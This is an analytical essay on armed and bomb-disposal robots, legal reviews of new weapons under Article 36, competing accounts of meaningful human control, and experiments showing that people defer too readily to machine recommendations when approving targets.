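When a robot lays a mine, a vehicle or person sets it off later, and nobody approves the explosion at that moment. An operator who approves every placement therefore authorises in advance whatever the mine eventually does. According to Lawand and colleagues, customary law requires a force that uses landmines to take particular care to limit their indiscriminate effects and to record their positions as far as possible. When active hostilities end, the force must also remove the mines, make them harmless to civilians or help others to remove them. These duties are the same whether a soldier or a robot lays the mine.

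Units also use the robots themselves as bombs. The Lowy Institute describes footage, released in January 2026, of a robot loaded with 12 anti-tank mines attacking Russian troops sheltering in a building. Anti-tank mines are designed for vehicles, but the brigade used them as one large charge against people. The Deccan Herald reported another assault in which several remotely controlled carts each carried 66 pounds (about 30 kilograms) of explosives. One exploded while the others stayed back, and two Russian soldiers then surrendered. The Dallas police used a similar technique, but in Ukraine it has become a way of fighting.

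Other robots carry guns. In the summer of 2025, one with a 12.7 mm machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days. Drones overhead detected enemy movement and passed targeting data to a remote operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps called this its "first fully robotic defensive operation of a position". The corps had no soldiers at the intersection, but a person still operated the robot.

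Remote operation seems to be typical. In April 2026 RAND described ground robots as "mostly still remotely operated", with autonomy confined to specific tasks such as identifying and highlighting enemy positions. Even this function could matter in law, because the Australian definition of a weapon includes targeting devices. It resembles software that marks mines for a disposal team, but marking an enemy position may lead to an attack on people.

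Armed robots depend on the same vulnerable radio links and cables as disposal robots, which is a strong reason to automate more. *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a TIME article reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), reports that some Ukrainian aerial drones can already attack without a human in the loop when communications fail. Ground robots have a harder task because they must find a way across broken terrain. Remote operation also requires operators, and Ukraine is short of soldiers.

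In February, a representative of Ukraine's armed forces told Janes (2026) that ground robots carried out "a very small portion" of lethal attacks. The number of ground robots is growing quickly, however. In April, President Zelensky ordered the military to field at least 50,000 of them during 2026. An official at the government's defence innovation platform expected contracts for 25,000 in the first half of the year, twice the total for 2025, according to the Milwaukee Independent (2026). These figures cover ground robots for all purposes, so they don't show how many will carry weapons.

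### A humanoid for bomb disposal and combat

In Ukraine, a gun mount or a load of explosives usually shows that a robot has become a weapon. A robot with hands might not need any alteration if it could pick up and use a rifle. The San Francisco company Foundation makes a two-legged robot, the Phantom MK-1, which it promotes for reconnaissance and bomb disposal as well as fighting. Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025) describes it as designed exclusively for warfare. Foundation co-founder Mike LeBlanc told TIME that he wanted the robot to use "any kind of weapon that a human can".

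Foundation has $24 million in research contracts with the American armed forces. It was also due to begin tests with the US Marine Corps in which its Phantom robots learn to place explosives on doors so that troops can enter. This falls somewhere between disposal and attack, because the robot aims the charge at a door but there may be people behind it.

The company's statements about human authorisation have varied. In November 2025, it said that the robots would not be autonomous and that human operators would make the final decision on whether to fire, according to Electronics360. By June 2026, according to a BBC article reprinted by Hiru News, its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, still wanted humans to approve lethal force before the system could act. But he thought that firing autonomously might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe, and that human authorisation was less critical in some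 situations.

These are the manufacturer's claims about its intentions, and they don't establish how the robot works. The exceptions still matter, because a robot that is allowed to fire without approval in an emergency must be able to do so. Its permission step would then be a setting that someone could switch off. If the robot could also find and choose its own targets, it might already be an autonomous weapon, judged by what it can do.

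The Phantom is a long way from doing any of this in battle. The MK-1 has no battery and can't operate in harsh weather, according to The Business Standard's *Could humanoid robots become the next soldiers on the battlefield?*, and TIME's reporters saw one collapse more than once. Accounts differ on what two Phantoms did in Ukraine. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* says Foundation sent them for logistics and reconnaissance tests. humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* reports Pathak as saying weaponisation was part of the testing there, while the American pilot programme was limited to handling weapons without firing them. Other makers of legged robots have opposed arming their machines, citing the risk of harm and ethical objections.

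### Does a modified robot need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty formally binds the treaty's parties, but Lawand and colleagues say it arguably extends to every state, because a state can't be sure of avoiding illegal weapons if it never checks. Sweden and the United States set up formal reviews in 1974, before the treaty existed, but by 2006 only a limited number of other states were known to have done the same.

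An army that puts a machine gun on a disposal robot should therefore carry out a review. The ICRC guide applies the duty to review to existing weapons when a modification alters their function, and to any weapon a state is acquiring for the first time, even one bought off the shelf. A disposal robot may not have been a weapon before, but the armed version is a new weapon for that army. McClelland's test for an upgrade is whether it affects the weapon's capability. In his example, a change that only makes a weapon lighter would not make it new. By the same reasoning, better tracks on a disposal robot probably wouldn't require a review, but software that let an armed robot choose its own targets would, even if the hardware stayed the same.

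Improvised weapons are harder to review. A state has to assess a weapon's normal or expected use, but not every possible misuse. A reviewer could hardly have foreseen soldiers strapping mines to a supply robot once, but if a brigade does so regularly, it has adopted a new method of warfare and the state ought to review it. McClelland wanted lawyers to give advice at each key decision in the purchasing process, but a workshop near the front may adapt a robot without going through that process. A humanoid that picks up a rifle poses a similar difficulty because nobody has modified it, so the reviewer would have to consider from the start which weapons its owner expects it to use. Each attack must still comply with IHL, whether or not anyone reviewed the robot.

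The duty concerns warfare, so it did not apply to the police in Dallas. In San Francisco, however, AB 481 made the police disclose the intended use, which led to a public vote.

Reviewers also disagree about whether to take a permission step into account. McClelland excluded rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, because commanders write them for particular operations. Lawand and colleagues included them in the ICRC guide, and wanted reviewers to attach conditions to their approval of a weapon where necessary. If an armed robot's software prevents it from firing until a person approves, the permission step is part of the design and belongs in the review on either view. If only the unit's orders require approval, a reviewer who follows McClelland would have to assess the robot as one that can fire without it. A reviewer who follows the ICRC guide could accept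 the robot on condition that an operator approves every shot, but commanders would then have to keep that condition in their orders.

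## What conditions make human control meaningful?

An operator can press "approve" without controlling what follows, whether the permission step is part of a robot's software or a unit's orders. Specialists in law, philosophy, psychology and engineering have tried to specify what else control requires. They agree that pressing a button by reflex is not control, but disagree about how much the person must know, whether anyone must be present at the moment of attack, and whether a machine may pick the target that the person considers.

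People disagree partly about the purpose of meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre described two schools of thought. One treats it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law. The other, which they called maximalist, treats it as a separate requirement, so a weapon that could obey every existing rule would still be unlawful if no human meaningfully controlled it.

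Horowitz and Scharre did not choose between the two, but they thought any useful account had to address three worries. Someone must be accountable if the weapon strikes the wrong target. People must keep moral responsibility for decisions such as weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. The weapon must be controllable, because a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets, while a faulty shell hits only one.

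### How much the person has to know

Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that armed forces already use. They reasoned that if almost no weapon in history met a definition of control, the definition could not show what was new about autonomy. One of their examples is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, all the information comes from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile after launch. They still considered the pilot in control, because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation to judge whether the shot is lawful.

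From such cases they drew three components of meaningful human control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and operators have had the training, so that people can control its use effectively.

The last component adds most to Article 36's 2013 list, which covered information, action and accountability. An operator may understand the scene well but not know how the machine behaves in it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, also discuss training and design as part of the quality of human involvement. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses two archers to explain why skill matters. Both want to hit the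 same bullseye and both decide to shoot, but only the expert has meaningful control. The expert senses the wind and shoots during a lull, while the novice shoots rashly and cannot guide the arrow to the target.

Experts disagree about how much information a person needs for control to be meaningful. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns on robotic weapons, demanded "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to stop the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people had fought without perfect, real-time awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They preferred Article 36's word "adequate", by which they meant enough information to make an informed decision about whether the action is lawful.

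Their reply shows that ICRAC's standard would exclude many accepted weapons, but not that the people using those weapons always knew enough. Also, someone who throws a rock has normally picked out the target, while someone who approves a machine's proposal may have seen the target only as a mark on a screen.

Another objection is that the information requirement is redundant. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway*, an article from a research centre at West Point, points out that the law of armed conflict already obliges combatants to gather relevant information before an attack, so the element "does not add value". This seems right as a criticism of a proposed new legal duty. But the existing duty falls on the attacker and does not specify what an engineer should put on the attacker's screen. A design principle can specify that even if it adds nothing to the law.

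Horowitz and Scharre's account of meaningful human control is best read as a description of existing practice. In a statement to delegates in Geneva, their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), presented its components as a way to understand how people control weapons that are not autonomous. CNAS left open whether the CCW should adopt the concept.

By this standard, the disposal operator in the invented road case probably knows too little about the object, the software's reliability on such a road, and who is nearby.

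### Time to think, and who picks the target

Even good information is of little use to an operator who has no time to consider it. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey, who chaired ICRAC, based his account on the psychological distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow deliberation. Automatic reasoning suits tasks such as riding a bicycle, but it suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile at a glance, but a quick look around might reveal that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats.

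Sharkey then ranked five ways of dividing the work between a person and a program.

| Level | Division of work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
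| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's rejection of level 3, which is a permission step, is the most direct challenge to the idea that approval is a safeguard. He rejected it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. His evidence was an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators at level 3 were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. One experiment of this kind is a good reason to distrust permission steps, but it is weak evidence for rejecting every version of them.

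Sharkey's own list of necessary conditions is also hard to reconcile with that verdict. The commander or operator needs full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to changes, active mental participation, enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack. None of these conditions is about who picks the target. At level 3, an operator with an hour, a live view and an abort button might meet all five, while a commander who personally picks the target in thirty seconds from an old photograph would not.

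The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is also thin. A list with one entry is just a proposal, and Sharkey warned that people may accept the top entry in a ranked list. His levels are therefore more useful as a guide to when people are likely to think badly than as a test of whether a particular person had control.

Sharkey's condition about time applies to a robot that asks to move a suspect object, although his verdict on level 3 doesn't automatically apply because he was writing about attacks. If the road is closed and nobody is waiting, the operator can ask for another camera angle before answering. If an ambulance is waiting in the queue, the same operator may accept the first explanation that fits the picture.

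### Guidance control

Sharkey concentrated on the person who starts the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, started with the broader philosophical question of when anyone is responsible for an action. They drew on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even though their actions have causes. Compatibilists can ask which kinds of delegation preserve responsibility. Some of their opponents think responsibility depends on a special human power that escapes ordinary causes, in which case handing any decision to a machine might remove responsibility altogether.

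They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of "guidance control", which sets two conditions on the process that leads a person to act.

The process that governs behaviour must be "moderately reason-responsive", meaning that it can recognise strong reasons for or against an action and act on them across a broad enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic person may see somebody in the street who needs help, and know that helping is right, yet be unable to go outside. The person recognises the reason, but the process that governs their behaviour doesn't respond to it.

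The process must also be the person's own, meaning they have taken responsibility for it. Someone who makes an important decision by tossing a coin knows the method is random and can't blame the coin for the result. By contrast, a victim of brainwashing may behave intelligently and respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to systems of people and machines, including the operators, the interface and the weapon. They adapted reason-responsiveness into a condition they called tracking and ownership into one they called tracing, and held that meaningful human control requires both.

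### Tracking: does the system respond to the right reasons?

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which was meant to separate knowledge from lucky guesses. Suppose a commander believes that children are inside a building. For Nozick, the commander knows this only if four things are true:

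- Children are inside.
- The commander believes that they are.
- If no children were inside, the commander would not believe it.
- If children were inside, including in somewhat different circumstances, the commander would believe it.

Devitt shows how a soldier can be right without meeting these conditions. The soldier is in a tank, about to fire at a building, when a normally reliable data feed warns of people outside. An enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence civilians really are walking past. The soldier's belief is true and well supported, but it doesn't track what is happening in the street, because the warning would have been the same if the street had been empty.

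Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a weapon system to represent the morally important facts correctly and to act on the reasons people have in light of those facts. If children are present and that is a reason not to attack, the system must detect them and hold back. If the facts change, its behaviour must change too.

Good test results don't prove that a system does this. The two philosophers described image software that separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, mine-detection software trained on pictures of recently buried mines might learn to react to disturbed earth. The operator on the road would see the object marked with high confidence but couldn't tell what had produced the mark.

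A robot can meet the tracking condition without a person approving each action. Suppose the disposal team wants its robot to stop whenever a person enters the danger area. If the robot reliably detects people there and stops, it responds to the team's reason for the rule. Tracking can also fail when an operator is present. If the operator approves every action the robot proposes, or the camera can't show a child behind a parked car, the robot will do the same thing whether or not the child is there.

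An attentive operator can also correct the machine's mistakes, because the operator is part of the system that has to respond. If the software misses the child but the operator sees her and refuses permission, the system as a whole has responded to the reason for stopping.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the condition to weapons. They thought that robots of the time could not reliably distinguish civilians who appeared to be taking part in the fighting from other civilians. In their view, such a robot would not be under meaningful human control if it could start attacks unsupervised in an unpredictable environment. They left open whether later weapons might meet the condition in suitable operations. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, had argued that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda had replied that proper targeting procedures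 before deployment could be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that a controller need not be near the attack in time or space, but doubted that existing procedures prepared commanders well enough.

Under this account, engineers still have to decide how much reliability is enough, and people may disagree about whose reasons count. Those reasons may also be bad. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and it does what she wants, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that both conditions hold and that she is culpable because she controlled the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre, by contrast, include lawfulness in the information that an operator needs.

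### Tracing: does anyone understand the system and own the result?

Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

That person need not be the one who acts last. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. With complex machines, it can trace back to other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they should in an emergency. The pilot also depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for that check, and responsibility may trace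 back to them if they have failed. Designers have a duty not to make the check impossible or unduly difficult for the pilot.

Responsibility can disappear even when everybody acts in good faith. In one example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Tracing requires someone who both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, and nobody in this example does both.

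The same gap could arise on the road. The developer may know that the detector misses more mines on unfamiliar ground, while the operator, who expects to answer for the decision, has never seen the test results. Giving the operator the error rates and training in how to use them would help to close the gap, but adding another confirmation button would not.

Tracing can also demand a lot of one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The questions include whether the weapon could comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. Making the general responsible doesn't ensure that the general can answer them. A weak reading of "in a position to understand"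 would make this worse, since a manual that nobody had read might then satisfy the condition.

### What engineers can build

Tracking and tracing don't specify what an engineer should build, so in *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) worked out four properties a designer could aim for. Their group included engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers.

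One property is an explicit limit on the situations in which people should use the system. Car makers already define the roads and weather in which an automated car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues added moral limits to these technical ones. For example, a person can use a hammer to injure someone, but that use is unacceptable. A disposal team might let its robot move objects on an open road but not beside an occupied house, even if the robot is physically able to move them there.

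People and machines also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. A driver may believe that the car is steering while its software treats the driver as in charge. Similarly, the operator of a bomb-disposal robot might take "approach" to mean that the robot will drive closer and look, when the program also has it grip the object. The operator would then have approved the movement but not the grip.

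Another property is a balance between ability, authority and responsibility, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues took from earlier work on human-machine systems. In short:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and should be responsible only for tasks they have authority over. An automated car that alerts its driver at the last second leaves the driver with authority but not the ability to use it. A manager who merely signs off on a program's hiring recommendations is in a similar position. If the disposal operator is allowed to refuse permission but can see only a frozen picture, the operator's authority exceeds their ability, and blaming them for an explosion would make them a scapegoat.

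The remaining property is a link between human decisions and the machine's actions. Before deciding, people should know that they are responsible for what the machine does as a result. Afterwards, investigators should be able to identify the decisions that led to the outcome. The disposal operator should understand the consequences before pressing "approve", and the record should also identify who wrote the plan and who chose the software. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledged that this property may demand more than the original tracing condition. It makes tracing easier to inspect, but a log of a button press cannot prove that the operator understood the proposal.

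The balance between ability, authority and responsibility may be the most useful of these properties, because checking for it can expose a bad arrangement before anything goes wrong. The evidence for the full set is limited, since the group derived the properties by reasoning from tracking and tracing and illustrated them with scenarios about an automated car and a hiring program. That makes them plausible design goals, but the group didn't measure how much control they give people in practice.

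In their 2025 survey, Liu and Xu proposed matching human authority to the risk of the task. AI could decide alone in low-risk, routine work and propose decisions under mandatory human supervision in moderate-risk work. In high-risk work, in which they included autonomous weapons, it should only support a human who makes the final decision. They added that the human's choice must change the outcome. For example, if a doctor rejects an AI diagnosis, the system has to let the doctor alter it and then use the altered version.

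Sorting tasks by risk shows where to put a human decision, but someone has to know the risk first. The command "move closer" may be harmless if the object on the road is an empty box and fatal if it is a device that reacts to movement. The requirement that a choice change the outcome is easier to apply. If the operator's refusal arrives after the gripper has closed, it is too late to prevent the danger. Still, Liu and Xu described meaningful human control as primarily an academic construct, closer to a philosophy of control than to a set of instructions.

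### Six conditions on the road

Between them, these accounts contain six conditions that apply to the disposal operator as well as to a person who approves an attack.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Enough knowledge of the object, the machine and the surroundings to judge the action | The camera can't show a person behind a parked car |
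| Time | A chance to deliberate and look for contrary evidence | A supervisor wants an answer at once because traffic is waiting |
| Competence | The skill to do the task and understand the machine's limits | The operator reads the confidence score as the chance of an explosion |
| Authority to refuse | Real power to reject the proposal | Orders tell the operator to accept every proposal above a certain score |
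| Causal effect | A decision that changes what the machine does | The robot has gripped the object before the refusal arrives |
| Responsibility | Someone who understands the system and knows they must answer for the result | The developer and operator each assume the other has checked the software |

Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for failing to meet another. An expert with an hour to decide still can't see behind the car, and an operator with a perfect view still lacks meaningful control if their orders forbid them to refuse. None of the accounts gives a number for how much information, time or skill is enough.

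### When many people share the decision

Sharkey's conditions apply to a single commander or operator at the time of the attack, but armed forces rarely make decisions that way. Merel Ekelhof, who studies how militaries select and attack targets, pressed this objection. The ICRC's blog post *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) questioned the common assumption that operators of crewed weapons have meaningful control because they handle the weapon directly. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof complained that nobody knew what the concept meant in practice. She argued that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions in which soldiers must apply them, and concluded that meaningful human control was "not the only, or the best, approach" to governing autonomous weapons.

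In an example from Horowitz and Scharre, lawyers, staff and commanders may examine and authorise a planned air strike on a fixed target before the pilot takes off. The pilot did not choose the target and relies on sensors and computers to find it, so an ordinary crewed aircraft could fail a test that looks only at the pilot. Decisions are also divided in an infantry attack, where a senior commander sets the rules of engagement, a local commander authorises the mission, and each soldier decides when to shoot. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* accordingly describes the human role at strategic, operational and tactical levels.

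Horowitz and Scharre accepted this division of work. In their view, each person could rely on others' decisions, though not blindly, and answer for their own. Tracing allows a similar division, because the person with the necessary understanding can be anywhere in the chain. Ekelhof's objection therefore applies most strongly to accounts that require the last operator to meet every condition.

Sharing the decision works less well for facts that can change. A lawyer can check the legal basis for a strike the day before, but cannot know that a family will take shelter in the building overnight. Somebody needs to be able to notice the family and stop the attack, or the system must reliably do so itself. Likewise, a bomb-disposal operator working from an approved plan needs to notice if the object on the road is not the one the plan describes.

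### Is the term too vague?

Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, showed that supporters of the phrase could disagree widely about what it meant. One state might require informed human approval of every action, another might accept a veto, and a third might consider the original programming enough. Several states told a 2015 meeting of experts that the concept was too vague, subjective and unclear. Lists of conditions reduce this vagueness but do not remove it. Crootof observed that states that accept Horowitz and Scharre's components can still argue about what counts as "sufficient information" or proper training.

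The usual reply is that law often needs flexible words. A duty to drive with reasonable care requires a lower speed on ice than on a dry road, without a separate rule for each surface. Mine clearance likewise requires "all reasonable effort". Crootof pointed out that the existing ban on weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" is also imprecise. States often find it easier to agree on a broad principle, such as a right to life, and work out the details later.

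Flexibility also helps because technologies operate at different speeds. Crootof cited cyber defence, where attacks move too fast for a person to approve every response, so a rule requiring approval could be dangerous. *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary published by the European Society of International Law, defended the "constructive ambiguity" of "meaningful human control" as a possible way to bridge states' positions. The ambiguity also lets negotiators discuss how much control people need without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins.

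Courts have applied the word "reasonable" to a great many disputes, so a driver or an employer can learn roughly what it requires. There is no comparable body of decisions on meaningful human control, and armed forces keep much of their targeting practice secret. A trained, informed person who monitors and approves every action is clearly in control, and someone who approves actions without assessing them is clearly not. Between those cases, a state could claim that programming alone was enough, and no court has settled the question.

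### Existing law as a floor

The vagueness of meaningful human control becomes more dangerous if states treat the standard as a substitute for existing legal rules. A commander might argue that a strike was acceptable because a well-informed operator approved it, even though the expected harm to civilians was excessive. Crootof proposed an "interpretive floor", under which states may interpret meaningful human control differently, but no interpretation should conflict with the principles of distinction, proportionality or precaution, or weaken the protection those principles already give. The strike would therefore remain unlawful, however careful the approval had been.

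The floor also applies when a demand for more human control would make people less safe. According to Horowitz and Scharre, at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming rockets or missiles under human supervision, because a person may not have time to respond to each one. If a new rule required separate approval for every interception, a rocket might hit civilians before the operator could approve shooting it down. Crootof's principle would count against giving the new rule priority.

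Maximalists can accept this floor, since it lets states add to IHL but not subtract from it. It doesn't settle whether they should add to it. Someone who thinks a human must make every decision to kill will still object to a machine that obeys all the existing rules, while someone who values control only for ensuring compliance may not.

Most humanitarian disposal work involves no attack, so many of its minimum requirements come from the mine action standards and the clearance organisation's procedures rather than the rules of distinction and proportionality.

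## How do people behave when asked to approve what a machine proposes?

An approver with good information, enough time and the authority to refuse can still accept a bad proposal. Psychologists distinguish two ways of relying too much on a machine. An error of commission means acting on wrong advice, such as letting a robot lift an object that the software misidentified. An error of omission means failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a reviewer passes over a mine that the software didn't mark. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject advice they had good reason to accept.

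Sharkey's case against permission steps relied on one experiment with a missile-control interface. Researchers have since run much larger experiments, all with simulated targets and most with civilian participants. Real incidents show how people behave under fire, but investigators have to reconstruct them and can't rerun them with a different operator.

### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback on each answer, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture.

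In most test rounds, the participants then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers said the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. Some recommendations were right and some matched the person's first answer, so this figure doesn't measure how often people followed bad advice. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. They had good reason to want help, so deferring to an adviser wasn't obviously a sign of bias.

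People's reliance on the machine also varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among those with the least, 25% among those in the middle, and 16% among those with the most. The last figure is uncertain because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had been to university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could tell whether the AI was right by checking the aircraft against a guide.

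| Measure | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The third row of figures is the most useful for judging a permission step, because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Even among people who could check the answer themselves, roughly one cadet in twelve and one civilian in five or six would be expected to change a decision to match the AI's wrong advice.

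The figures for rejecting correct advice probably overstate the problem. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if a person switched to it, so someone who was already right and kept their answer could count as having rejected it. The analysis seems to have included such people, because it covered 1,592 rounds, close to the total expected for AI advice of any kind. That total is about 1,560, based on 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions.

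The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. An armed force would want its officers to behave like the cadets, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't prove military training was the cause. The cadets were volunteers from one country, were much better at the task to begin with, and took the test three years after the civilians. They also took it as a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, in conditions very different from combat.

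### Reversing a decision to kill

People deferred to a machine far more often when they couldn't check its advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated drone mission and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians and say how confident they were. They then heard a robot's opinion, decided again, and chose whether to fire a missile.

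The robot told the participants that it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right. The researchers ran the experiment once in a laboratory and once online.

| Result | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
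| Identifications correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Consulting someone else is reasonable when your own memory is shaky. The participants' confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55 out of 100, and those who kept their answers had been more confident than those who changed them. But they gave the robot too much credit. In the online experiment, participants rated it as better at the task than they were, although nobody had told them how either had performed.

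The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid was no more persuasive than a projection of one. Online, people reversed 65.1% of their identifications when a plain machine responded only in a text box, compared with 67.9% when the robot was an animated humanoid. A label on a bomb-disposal operator's screen may therefore influence the operator nearly as much as a talking robot would.

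Holbrook and colleagues warned that their task didn't resemble real military procedures, and their participants weren't soldiers. Still, the difference between their results and those from West Point is striking. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but a plausible reason is that the cadets could look at the aircraft and the guide again, while the drone participants had only a memory of a brief image. The operator in the road case could be in either position. They can check the proposal if the robot can send a view from another angle, but if the picture has frozen, they can only decide whether to believe the label.

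Soldiers can be persuaded on moral questions too. In a field study by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American military cadets worked with an adviser for three months of a course. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 48% changed their answer, and whether the adviser was a robot or a human made almost no difference. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

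The dilemma had no correct answer and the human adviser was just as persuasive as the machine, so this isn't automation bias in the usual sense. The experiment also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. But the result matters for any system that recommends an attack as well as identifying a target, since an approver's judgement about acceptable harm may depend on which recommendation came last. None of these experiments involved disposal technicians.

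### When the machine is nearly always right

Experiments usually include a lot of wrong advice so that researchers can measure how people respond to it. A machine in daily use should be wrong much less often. Its mistakes are then harder to notice, because the person approving its proposals sees only a few bad ones among many good ones.

In the experiments of Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, people missed a target 7% of the time when it was present in half the trials and 30% of the time when it was present in only 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. (This Horowitz is the psychologist Todd Horowitz, not Michael Horowitz of the aircraft experiments.) Even rarer targets can be harder to spot. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare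 Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. Radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average effect may be smaller than the published one.

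Telling people after every answer whether they were right made the bias stronger. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A disposal operator's experience may have the same effect, since each time the robot moves an object safely, the operator has another reason to expect the next proposal to be sound.

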